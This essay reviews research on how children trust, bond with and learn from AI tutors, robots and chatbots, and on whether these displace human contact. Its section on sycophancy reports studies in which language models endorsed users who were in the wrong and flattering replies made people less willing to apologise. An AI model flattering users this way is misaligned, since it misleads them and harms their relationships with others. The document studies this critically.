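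A child who asks a program its favourite colour doesn't necessarily believe it has one. In a study of eight- to ten-year-olds by Oh, Zhang and Xu, children asked fewer personal questions as they got used to a chatbot, and mostly requested information instead. If they had thought they were making a friend, they should have asked more personal questions. The same researchers asked children why it was wrong to throw Alexa into a box. Many talked about money and usefulness, and one compared it to buying a house and smashing it. Children who are kind to a machine may just be taking care of an expensive object.

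Children's ideas about what kind of mind a machine has can affect how much they trust it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) tested this in three studies with 287 American children aged six to nine. They showed the children pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and told them what each one could do. The "mind" robot could work things out, remember, choose and talk. The "heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving, and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and a fourth robot could do none of these things. In the second study, they also explained what each robot could not do and checked that the children had understood. The 96 children in that study gave these average ratings, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (a lot).

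| Robot | How smart? | How nice? | Want to learn from it? | Want to be friends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Heart | 1.51 | 2.45 | 1.62 | 1.98 |
| Body | 1.34 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 1.75 |
| None of these | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.99 | 1.27 |

The children distinguished clever machines from kind ones, and this distinction became clear at age seven or eight. Older children were also less eager to learn from the robots or make friends with them.

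In the third study, another 96 children chose between the mind robot and the heart robot. Half of them heard the two robots give different names for an object. Children from about seven and a half believed the mind robot more often than chance would predict, while younger children showed no clear preference. The other half imagined giving stickers, toys and cookies to children who had none, and chose whether to give the same amount as the mind robot or the heart robot. They did not favour either robot at any age.

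That last result bears on moral development, because the heart robot supposedly knew nice from mean and the children still didn't prefer its example. The evidence is weak, since the children never heard how much either robot gave and so had little reason to choose between them. Still, advertising a tutor as caring may make it seem nicer to an eight-year-old without making her more likely to follow its example.

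In a 2026 essay, Şahin worries that small children, who readily believe that toys have minds, will believe this even more readily of programs that talk like people. Şahin suggests occasionally reminding children that the program is a tool. The evidence suggests that three-year-olds need such reminders more than ten-year-olds do. But a child who knows that a program isn't alive may still not recognize when it is wrong.

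### Too much trust and too little

Suppose Nadia's program gives her 100 hints and 95 are correct. If she believes them all, she picks up five mistakes. If the first mistake comes at the twentieth hint and she ignores everything after it, she avoids the other four but misses 76 good hints. Either way she learns less than she could, and the more often a tutor is right, the more good hints she misses by giving up on it.

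Children can trust a person or machine too much because of traits, such as confidence or friendliness, that have little to do with being right. In Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch's *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (2014), four- and five-year-olds preferred a confident speaker to a hesitant one. When the hesitant speaker had the better record, the older children were more likely to side with her. The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) reports that both children and adults mistake poise for expertise, though children become more discerning by about eight. Caroline van Straten and colleagues found that seven- to ten-year-olds trusted a robot more if it had made small talk, such as asking how they were.

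Children also trust people who give them more information. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026), 225 children aged 4 to 11 listened to two puppets. One said only that "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is true by definition, while the other said that a dibleur was a bird, which could be false. Children preferred to learn from the second puppet, unless what it said was plainly false. This habit is sensible with people, who usually have less to say about subjects they don't know. But a language model can produce a fluent, friendly and confident paragraph about almost anything, even when it is wrong. The experiments did not involve AI tutors, but children would probably respond to them in the same way.

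Children can also trust a robot too little. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* describes a word-guessing game in which a human or robot partner gave a run of right answers and then a run of wrong ones. Among 168 children aged four to seven, the older ones were less trusting than both the younger ones and a separate group of 168 adults, and errors made them more sceptical still. Mao's *How do children trust STEM And Non-STEM information from robots?* (2025), an Oxford master's thesis on 107 Chinese children aged four to six, found that those with a better understanding of other minds were less inclined to trust a robot even when it was the accurate one.

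Cinzia Di Dio and colleagues had three- to nine-year-olds play a guessing game with a partner that was first right, then wrong, then right again. Children came to trust both human and robot partners again, but only after more correct guesses than they had needed to trust them at the start.

Noticing the mistakes is harder. In the laboratory, children can spot an unreliable speaker because they already know what a brush is. Nadia is using a tutor because she doesn't yet know how to add fractions, so a wrong explanation may seem as good to her as a right one. She would need someone who knows the subject to check her work occasionally and tell her which hints were wrong.

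### When Moxie stopped working

A child can be fond of a machine and still know that it is a machine. Moxie was a talking robot for children aged about five to ten, which the American company Embodied sold for $799. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi cite it as an example of a robot that expresses empathy and emotional support. It depended on language models running on remote servers, so it could talk only while somebody paid for them.

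In December 2024 Embodied announced that an investor had pulled out, that the company was closing and that the robots would soon stop working. Parents posted videos of their children crying at the news. The company provided a letter to help parents explain the news, and later released software that let owners with some technical skill run the robot from a computer at home.

The tears show that some children had grown attached to Moxie in the everyday sense, but not that it was an attachment figure in Bowlby's sense, someone a frightened child runs to for safety. Children also cry over lost stuffed toys. Parents are unlikely to post videos of children who weren't upset, so the videos don't show how common the reaction was. They also don't show how long the sadness lasted, or whether any child became warier of people afterwards, as may happen when a mentor leaves after a few months.

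Still, a stuffed rabbit doesn't depend on its maker's finances, and it never answers the child. When Embodied failed, every Moxie was at risk of shutting down at about the same time, and parents were left to console their children. When Nadia's school let Mr Adeyemi go, he could at least tell her himself that it wasn't her fault, and she might still run into him at the shops.

Children feel less affection for a program that teaches fractions than for a robot built to be a friend. But a child who confides in an AI tutor can still lose it when her school changes suppliers or the company retires the product. If Nadia has told only her AI tutor about the girl who stopped speaking to her, she loses the only place where she talked about it when the school cancels the subscription.

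## Can a machine change how a child treats other people?

Suppose Leo, the boy who jeered at Nadia's wrong answer, spends a year with a tutoring program. He can interrupt it, insult it or switch it off, and it will keep helping him politely. He might begin to treat his classmates the way he treats the program, or he might copy its patient manner. Either would be carry-over, a change in how a child treats people that results from time spent with a machine. Carry-over can happen even when the machine hasn't displaced a human mentor.

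To show that a machine's influence carries over to other people, researchers have to observe children with other people, preferably once the machine is out of the room, and compare them with similar children who didn't use one. Most of the well-known experiments lack at least one of these.

### A robot in the closet

Some children feel they owe a machine fair treatment. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, had 90 children each spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that the researchers controlled over a wireless link. It shook hands, talked about coral and played a guessing game. It also asked for a hug, and 94 per cent of the children gave it one. Then an experimenter cut the game short, told Robovie to go into the closet and shut it in, despite its scripted protests that this was unfair, that her words hurt its feelings and that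 it was scared of being in there alone.

In interviews immediately afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to shut the robot in a closet, while 98 per cent said this about a person and none said it about a broom. Each age group had 30 children, and the oldest were the least inclined to side with the robot.

| What children said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
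| It was not all right to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| It was not all right to stop its turn in the game | 70% | 93% | 57% |
| I would need to comfort it if it told me it was sad | 83% | 93% | 67% |
| It could be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| A person can't sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% |

Children who were asked about throwing Alexa into a box often talked about money. With Robovie, 44 per cent objected to putting it in the closet because that was unfair to the robot or bad for it. Yet most of them thought it was all right to sell Robovie, so they didn't give it the standing of a person.

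The robot's protest may have swayed the children, but every child heard it, so the experiment can't show how they would have judged a robot that didn't protest. If the protest did matter, a company could write similar lines for a tutoring program to keep a child from logging off. The researchers measured what children thought they owed a robot, but not how they treated their siblings or classmates afterward. A child who defends a robot may also have been kind before meeting it.

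### Following a robot's lead

Robots can also influence what children say and do. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People often went along with the actors, although the right answer was obvious. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated his experiment in *Children conform, adults resist*, using three small humanoid robots in place of the actors.

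The researchers tested 43 children aged seven to nine, 21 alone and 22 with the robots, and told them it was an eye test. The robots gave wrong answers in 12 of the 18 rounds. In those rounds, the children with robots made more mistakes than the children who were alone, and 74 per cent of their mistakes matched the robots' answer. Random mistakes would have matched about half the time, since each round had two wrong answers. In the other six rounds, the children with robots did no worse than the children who were alone, so the robots hadn't merely distracted them.

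Vollmer and colleagues also tested 60 adults, who gave in to three human actors but not to the robots. The children's experiment had no human actors, so it can't show whether three classmates would have swayed the children more than the robots did. The experimenter had also treated the robots as fellow participants, and some children may have been deferring to her. Still, the contrast with the adults is a reason not to assume that children will resist a machine because adults do.

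Sharing requires a child to give something up, which agreeing about a line does not. In Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi's experiment, children showed no preference for following the kind robot's example, but they never heard how much it gave. Seeing a robot give might influence children, as seeing a person give to charity influenced schoolchildren. To find out, researchers could have children take turns with a robot at a game and let them give away some of their winnings after each round. Some children would play with a generous robot, some with a stingy one and some with no robot. Without the last group, the researchers couldn't tell whether the generous robot had made children more generous or the stingy one had made them meaner. They would also need to check whether the children shared more at school the next day.

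A habit of speech is easier to trace from a machine to a person. In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021) taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" whenever a talking robot character spoke too slowly. A parent, and later a researcher, then slowed down in the same way. According to the University of Washington (2021), most children tried the word on their parents, but as a game or an inside joke about acting like a robot. They rarely used it with the researcher and often waited patiently for her to finish. The Loh Down on Science reports that 18 per cent said it to a stranger, which would be four of the 22.

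The habit therefore carried over, but the children chose whom to use it with. This is good news for parents who fear that a child who barks orders at Alexa will do the same to people. However, "bungo" was a new, silly word that the children had known for less than a day. Leaving out "please" is harder for a child to notice, and she may do it with a machine for years.

### A month with a robot at home

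Of these experiments, one with autistic children comes closest to showing that a machine can improve how children deal with people. Many autistic children have difficulty with joint attention, the ability to share attention with someone, as when a girl follows her father's gaze to a bird and looks back at him. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving social skills in children with ASD* (autism spectrum disorder), put a small tabletop robot in the homes of 12 autistic children, aged 6 to 12, for a month.

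Each day the child, the robot and a caregiver, usually the mother, spent about half an hour on stories and games. In one game, the child built a rocket on a screen while the caregiver looked away, then explained to the caregiver how to build the same one. In another, the child worked out how a character in a story was feeling. The robot looked at the screen and then at the caregiver, to get the child to follow its gaze. The children averaged 23 sessions, or nearly 11 hours.

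To test joint attention, a researcher played with each child without the robot and tried six prompts, such as saying the child's name or looking at something. The nine children whose results the researchers could use had these average scores:

| When the test took place | Average score |
|---|---|
| 30 days before the robot arrived | 16.89 |
| The day it arrived | 15.67 |
| The last day with it | 20.89 |
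| 30 days after it left | 18.22 |

The improvement appeared with a person and without the robot, as carry-over requires. Practice at the test probably doesn't explain it, because scores hadn't risen between the first two tests. But the children happened to score rather low on the day the robot arrived, which makes the gain look larger. Measured from the average of the first two scores (16.28), the gain is 4.6 points instead of 5.2. A month after the robot left, the average was no longer clearly above its starting level.

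The greater weakness is that the study had no control group. For a month, these families set aside half an hour a day for games in which a child had to talk to a parent, and they might have gained as much from the same games without the robot. Scassellati and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the robot's contribution from everything else, and they call the study a pilot. They suspect that the robot helped, because in earlier work autistic children were more sociable towards an adult when the third partner was a robot than when it was a tablet game or another adult. The caregivers also reported that the children made more eye contact with other people, but they had put a month's work into the programme and may have seen what they hoped to see.

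Other studies of joint attention have had mixed results. *Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes an experiment by Kumazaki and colleagues in which autistic children responded better to a person's gaze after five minutes of practice with a robot. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* reviews studies in which the robot had no advantage over a person. In one, 30 autistic children did equally well with either partner, though they looked at the robot for longer. In another, five children had about eight sessions with each. They made similar progress with both but needed more prompting from the robot.

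Nadia and Leo have followed other people's gaze since they were babies, so none of these studies can show that a robot would improve their manners. A parent also joined every session of the home study, whereas an AI tutor usually works with a child alone. If the robot helped, it may have done so largely by giving parent and child something to talk about.

### The toy that couldn't open a present

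Researchers wrote the lines that the robots in these experiments spoke. Toys that run on language models can reply to whatever a child says, though not always well. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (2026) describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy, at children's centres in London. The children were three to five years old, according to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*.

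Several children hugged or kissed Gabbo and told it that they loved it. When one five-year-old did this, the toy replied with a reminder to follow the guidelines. When a three-year-old told it "I'm sad", it misheard, called itself a happy little bot and asked what to talk about next. Another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, and it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's or ignored a child who interrupted, and some children were visibly frustrated.

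Another three-year-old would probably have torn off the imaginary wrapping paper. In pretend play, children practise agreeing on a story and keeping it going together, and playing with Gabbo gave them poor practice at this. Emily Goodacre, one of the Cambridge researchers, fears that children will start telling such toys about their feelings instead of telling an adult, and will get comfort from neither. That is a prediction about months of use, which film of a play session can't test. The researchers deliberately kept the study small so they could watch closely, and its examples are better evidence about this toy than about how such toys affect children.

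Better engineering would prevent many of these failures, as Grindal expects, but he thinks a toy that listened well would be more worrying, because small children would bond with it more closely and grow to be like it. His evidence is an experiment from the early 1930s, in which the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella raised a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son Donald. They gave up after nine months, by which time Donald was behaving like a chimpanzee in some ways. The experiment followed only one boy, with no comparison child, and Gua was a living playmate who shared his days. It makes copying plausible for a toddler who carries a talking toy all day, but hardly for a ten-year-old who does fractions with a program.

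### A program that takes the child's side

A program's advice can also affect how a child treats other people. Leo might tell his tutor about the joke and complain that Nadia is sulking. A sycophantic program, one that agrees with users or flatters them instead of telling them what is true or useful, might reply that he was only being funny and that she is too sensitive.

The best evidence that such replies matter comes from adults. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the person to be in the wrong in every case. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, still endorsed the person's actions 51 per cent of the time on average. Companies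 have since replaced many of these models, so the rate may be different now.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, whose average age was 38. In one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat with a model randomly assigned to either endorse or disapprove of their behaviour. Those with the endorsing model were 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship, a difference of about half a point.

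In the other two experiments, people imagined being in a quarrel, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Of those who read a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who read a flattering one. These are large effects from reading one reply. But Cheng and colleagues had no neutral reply for comparison, so the difference may have come from flattery making people stubborn or from criticism making them sorry. They also measured only what people intended and wrote, and didn't check whether anyone made up with a friend.

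The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may explain part of the effect. Hoffman advised parents to do the opposite and draw a child's attention to the person he had hurt. If the program talks only about Leo's side, he still won't know that Nadia has stopped raising her hand.

The flattery worked equally well whether people believed the reply came from an AI or a person, and a machine-like tone didn't weaken it. If children respond as adults do, reminding Leo that his tutor is only a program won't protect him. People also rated the flattering replies more highly and were 13 per cent more inclined to return. A company that trains its tutor on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without meaning to.

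The effect could be stronger or weaker in children than in adults. Children followed Vollmer's robots when adults didn't, and a ten-year-old has had less practice at noticing his own excuses. But an adult can quarrel with a sister by text and never hear another opinion, while Leo's classmates saw what he did and Ms Reyes will raise it with him in the morning. An experiment in which a program encouraged children to be unkind would be hard to run ethically. Researchers could ask children about quarrels in a story instead.

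### Five minutes a day for a month

A program might also change how much people seek out company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 people to chat with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. These participants were also adults, about 40 years old on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

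These assignments made little difference to loneliness. People who used voice were very slightly less lonely at the end than people who typed, and people assigned personal topics were very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own. The result that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their differences at the start.

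But the participants decided how long to chat. Someone whose marriage broke up in the second week might well have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. On average, participants also socialised slightly less at the end of the month than at the beginning. Since everybody in the trial used the chatbot, the drop could be due to the time of year.

The impersonal conversations, on subjects such as how history shaped technology, were the most like tutoring. Heavy users who had these conversations cut back less on seeing people than heavy users who chose their own topics, but they became more dependent on the chatbot. Limiting a program to schoolwork may therefore not prevent dependence, although this finding is also based on how long people chose to chat.

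Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the trial. A child who used an AI tutor for half an hour every school day would reach that total in a week.

### One session or a school year

Most of the experiments with children lasted less than an hour, and a year of use could have different effects. Robots are appealing partly because they are new, and Scassellati and colleagues note that the results of early robot studies tended to fade as children got used to the machines. Other effects may take time to appear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot, so a single-session experiment would end before a relationship formed.

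Small effects can also build up, depending on how fast they wear off. Suppose each session with a flattering program makes Leo one point less willing to apologise, on a scale of 100. If half of the accumulated loss wears off before the next session, his loss levels off at two points (1 ÷ 0.5). If only a twentieth wears off, it levels off at 20 points (1 ÷ 0.05). A one-session experiment would measure a loss of one point in both cases, so its result wouldn't show whether the problem was trivial or serious. The autistic children in the home study kept about half of their gain after a month without the robot, but there were only nine of them, so this is a very rough guide. The effects of flattery may also wear off faster or slower than those of practice in joint attention.

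This calculation leaves out the people who correct a child. If Leo snaps at Ms Reyes as he snaps at his tutor, she will tell him to stop, and his friends may too. A child who has lost some of his time with people gets fewer of these corrections, so bad habits from a machine are more likely to last in the same children whom displacement has already affected.

Organisations that write about children and AI have paid little attention to any of this. Shah and Murphy-Reuter say that most discussion begins with safety, including privacy, bias and misinformation. The review they cite came from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital and covered documents that leading global organisations published between 2020 and 2025. About 5 per cent of the research dealt with relationships, which would fit two documents out of 38. This figure describes what these organisations publish, not how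 many experiments psychologists have run. Shah and Murphy-Reuter think researchers could already do the missing work, since studies have examined whom young children trust. They ask funders to pay for studies that follow children over time.

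## Are AI tutors taking the place of human contact?

The first claim in the argument from displacement is that AI tutors reduce the time children spend with people. How often this happens matters because bad habits picked up from a program do more harm to a child who has lost some of the people who would correct her. Researchers could test the claim by measuring how long children talk with adults before and after they start using an AI tutor, but hardly anyone has done so. Trials record how much children use the programs, and surveys record whom children turn to for help. Both give only indirect evidence, and they seem at first to disagree.

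### Khanmigo in Tennessee

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. It ran for two school years (2024 to 2026) in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students there who fall behind in mathematics attend daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes with a teacher or specialist, in groups of about four to eight. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions practising on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software, without an AI tutor.

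Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more in mathematics than the others. In the second year, when they practised more, the extra gain was about 0.08, enough to move a child in the middle of a group of 100 past 3 others. For students who stayed in the remedial sessions all that year, the estimate is 0.14. But an hour of practice on Khan Academy without Khanmigo seems to teach about as much, so the AI tutor may have added very little.

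Students seldom messaged Khanmigo, though 96 per cent of the 563 students whose records the researchers could match did so at least once in the second year. The median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and sent it nothing in 83 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

About 39 per cent of the messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24 per cent were clicks on a suggested prompt, and 13 per cent were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5 per cent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were unrelated to the exercise, such as a request for an essay about the history of pizza. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students used it no more than before.

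Adults stayed in the room throughout this trial, and students in both groups attended 94 per cent of their sessions. But a child can sit near a teacher without talking to her, and the half-hour a week that students spent on Khan Academy replaced other activities in those sessions. In four of the schools, the other grades did all their remedial work on software, so the new program can hardly have reduced conversation much. In another four, the other grades used no software, so Khan Academy may have taken some time away from a teacher's explanations.

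Oreopoulos and Low did not measure how often teachers and students spoke, so contact may have fallen unnoticed in some schools. If it did, the practice exercises probably displaced more of it than conversation with Khanmigo did, because students talked with Khanmigo so little.

### A reading tutor that many children never opened

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested whether a human helper could get younger children to use an AI reading tutor. They ran one trial with 174 children in after-school programmes and another with 181 during the school day. The children were in first to fifth grade, and more than 80 per cent came from poor families. All were supposed to have at least two 30-minute sessions a week.

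The researchers randomly assigned each child to use the program alone or in a small group with a helper. The helpers were programme staff in the after-school trial and middle-school students who did well in English in the other. In each session, the helpers, who did not teach reading, checked in with the children for 10 minutes, kept them working on the program for 15 minutes, and then talked with them briefly about how it had gone.

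| Result | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Children working alone who ever used the program | 61% | 53% |
| Average use when working alone | 2.2 minutes a week | 5.2 minutes a week |
| Extra use with a helper | 1.0 minute a week | 4.4 minutes a week |
| Stories read when working alone | 0.28 a week | 1.14 a week |
| Extra stories read with a helper | 0.20 a week | 0.92 a week |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores | None detectable | None detectable |

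The helpers raised the number of stories read by 71 and 80 per cent, even though they spent half of each session on other things. But these increases were from a very low base. Over the whole study, the helpers added about 22 minutes of use per child after school and 98 minutes during school, while the program's maker recommends 30 minutes every week. The helpers also made no clear difference to whether a child ever logged on.

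A program that children use for two to five minutes a week can't take much time away from human contact. Robinson told Chalkbeat that some teachers may have had children do other things instead of using the AI tutor, which may have been good for them.

The children with helpers also had human company that the others did not, and they got it through using the AI tutor. A seven-year-old who chats with a thirteen-year-old for ten minutes twice a week might benefit even if her reading doesn't improve. Robinson and colleagues measured minutes, stories and test scores, so they could not have detected such a benefit.

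In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, researcher Susanna Loeb says the biggest finding about AI tutors so far is that very few students take them up. She adds that no solid research shows they can work at scale in the United States. The chief executive of Amira, which sells an AI reading tutor to several states, replies that many independent teams have found benefits from his product. A mother in New Mexico said her son refused to start when he saw the purple-haired character on the screen. Her district has since decided to stop using Amira for tutoring.

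Low use of AI tutors limits how much human contact they can displace, but use may grow. Khan Academy has redesigned Khanmigo to join in during practice without being asked, and other companies are adding voices and memory. If these changes make children want to talk to an AI tutor, it will teach better but also be more likely to take the place of human contact.

### The chatbots that children choose

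Children who ignore the AI tutor at school may still use a chatbot at home. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March. Among those who used AI, 40 per cent said they used ChatGPT most often, while only 4 per cent named an educational tool or their school's AI. Evidence about school tutors is therefore of little use for understanding most of the AI that children use, and vice versa.

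Khanmigo won't give a child the answer, whereas ordinary ChatGPT will usually do a whole worksheet if asked. Korchevskyi describes an experiment with about a thousand Turkish high-school students, in which those who had practised with ordinary ChatGPT did 17 per cent worse in a later exam than those who had practised without AI. According to Oreopoulos and Low, a version restricted to tutoring did not cause this harm.

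Common Sense Media also asked children whom they would go to first, if they had the choice, about four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | A trusted adult first | An AI chatbot first |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about the future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

Most children still prefer people, and another 32 per cent would go first to a friend about their feelings. Children are most likely to turn to AI first for schoolwork, especially when they are older. At ages 9 to 12, 14 per cent would ask a chatbot about schoolwork first, compared with 38 per cent at 16 and 17. In a second survey, of 1,017 teenagers in April and May, respondents also said that when stuck on schoolwork they would rather work it out themselves or ask a teacher, parent or friend than turn to AI (Langreo and Baker, 2026, *How Teens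 Are Using AI*).

Children's preferences don't show what they do. A girl who would rather ask her teacher may still ask ChatGPT at nine in the evening, because her teacher is at home. The surveys don't show whether, without ChatGPT, she would have asked her father in the next room or given up.

### Feeling less connected

The most quoted evidence of displacement comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that works on civil rights and technology. Half of the approximately 1,030 students surveyed agreed that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher, and 38 per cent said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they didn't understand something.

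Laird and colleagues also compared students by how many ways their schools used AI. In schools with few or no uses, 46 per cent of students felt less connected, compared with 56 per cent in schools with many uses. The gap would probably be much bigger if AI in the classroom were the main cause of this feeling. Many students may have been giving an opinion about AI rather than describing a change they had noticed. The difference was larger for preferring AI to a teacher, at 25 per cent in schools with few or no uses and 52 per cent in schools with many. Using AI more may lead students to prefer it, or schools may adopt more of it where students are already keen.

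More than half of the teachers in the same research said AI gave them more time to interact directly with their students. They could be right even if many students feel less connected. A teacher who saves an hour on marking may spend it with the three children who need her most, while the other 25 notice only that they now work on laptops.

*Hand in Hand* also reports that 42 per cent of students said they "or a friend of theirs" had used AI as a friend or companion, and the same share gave this answer about mental health support. Counting friends inflates such figures a great deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that one student in ten has used AI as a companion, that each student knows the habits of four friends, and that friends are no more alike than strangers. The chance that at least one of the five has done so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, even though 90 per cent of students never have.

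Surveys that ask teenagers only about themselves give lower numbers. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025 and found that 54 per cent had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, 16 per cent for casual conversation and 12 per cent for emotional support or advice. In October, *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) put the share of teens using chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support at four in five. That figure combines two very different uses, so it doesn't contradict Pew's.

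Common Sense Media found that 54 per cent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. This doesn't show whether AI made the children lonely or lonely children turned to AI, and the same is true of the adults who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT. Even the daily users were mostly happy with their lives, rating them 7.9 out of 10 on average, against 8.5 for children who never used AI.

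### Questions that no longer reach the teacher

When a child takes a question to a chatbot, her teacher loses a chance to learn how she is doing. Suppose Nadia asks ChatGPT at home why she can't add the denominators of two fractions. She may get a good explanation, but her teacher doesn't find out that she was confused, or that she has disliked asking questions in class since a classmate laughed at her.

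Beck Tench of the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard says in ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) that AI is already taking the place of human contact, because students now ask chatbots questions they would normally ask teachers. Her centre's report draws on a survey of more than 1,000 American teachers and principals and on interviews with young people. It also describes "two-way suspicion", in which teachers and students each suspect the other of using AI. Some students said they wrote less well than they could because they feared a teacher would accuse them of cheating. Such suspicion can damage a relationship without reducing contact time, so measuring only contact time would miss it.

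Older students have described something similar among themselves. Irene Hou and colleagues interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities for a study published in 2025. Some said that when they asked another student for help, they were told to try ChatGPT, and some felt more isolated as a result. These were adults in a subject where chatbots are unusually useful, and a few interviews can't show how common the experience is. Still, the change they described could affect even students who don't use AI, because a friend they ask for help may send them to a chatbot instead.

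School and personal use of AI also overlap. Among students who talk with AI for personal reasons, 31 per cent told Laird and colleagues that they do so on a device or program their school provided. A school that buys an AI tutor to teach fractions may therefore find that children also talk to it about personal matters.

### Schools that change what adults do

Most schools that adopt AI tutors keep their teachers. Alpha School has deliberately changed the adults' job, with children using software for two hours a day and adults serving as "guides". How much attention a child gets there depends mainly on the number of children per adult.

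The same tutoring software could go with about twice as much individual attention as children get in an ordinary classroom, or half as much, depending on how many children each adult supervises. If a teacher with 25 children divided a six-hour day equally among them, each would get 14.4 minutes of her attention. A guide with 12 children could give each of them 30 minutes, and a guide with 50 could give each of them 7.2. In practice, attention doesn't divide so neatly, and a good lesson reaches everyone at once. Parents at Alpha's original school in Austin, Texas, paid about $40,000 a year in 2025, which can pay for a lot of staff. In December 2024, Arizona approved Unbound Academy, a publicly funded online school based on the same two-hour model. Its students don't share a building with their guides, so even a generous ratio would give them a different sort of contact.

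England's plan for AI tutoring is aimed at pupils whose families can't afford private tutors, so the tools wouldn't replace a tutor they already have. The Department for Education has said it will try out the tools in schools this year, and that up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15, could benefit within two years. In June, human tutors asked the department to consult them first, according to Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*. They feared that the tools would lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. Tutors have an obvious interest in the matter, but they could still be right about oversight.

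Whether the English plan displaces human tutors depends on the year it is compared with. After the pandemic, the government subsidised human tutoring in schools through the National Tutoring Programme, which ended in 2024. For a pupil who had no tutor in 2025, after the subsidy ended, an AI tutor replaces no one. But the same pupil may have had a human tutor in 2023 and now have an AI one instead, although the government ended the tutoring programme well before it announced the AI plan. England's product standards for AI in schools cover how the software should behave, but not how many adults a school employs.

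The federal Department of Education made AI a priority for school grants this year and specifically mentioned AI tutors. Korchevskyi reports that commenters on the draft warned that children would spend less time with their teachers. The department agreed that the human element was important but did not change the text. New York City, by contrast, has suspended the use of generative AI by students up to eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year.

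### The same program and two children

Ben is twelve and used to spend 30 minutes a week with a remedial mathematics teacher. His school now has him spend that time on a practice program with an AI tutor while an assistant watches the room. Kofi, also twelve, goes to a school in Ghana where nobody had time to give him extra help. His school now gives him two sessions a week with an AI tutor in addition to his ordinary lessons.

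Ben loses 18 hours with his teacher over a 36-week school year. In the Tennessee trial, each hour on Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised mathematics scores by about 0.0072 standard deviations compared with the usual remedial sessions. If that rate held for Ben, he would end the year about 0.13 standard deviations (18 × 0.0072) ahead of where his old sessions would have left him. He might gain less, because the students in Tennessee still had a teacher or specialist in the room.

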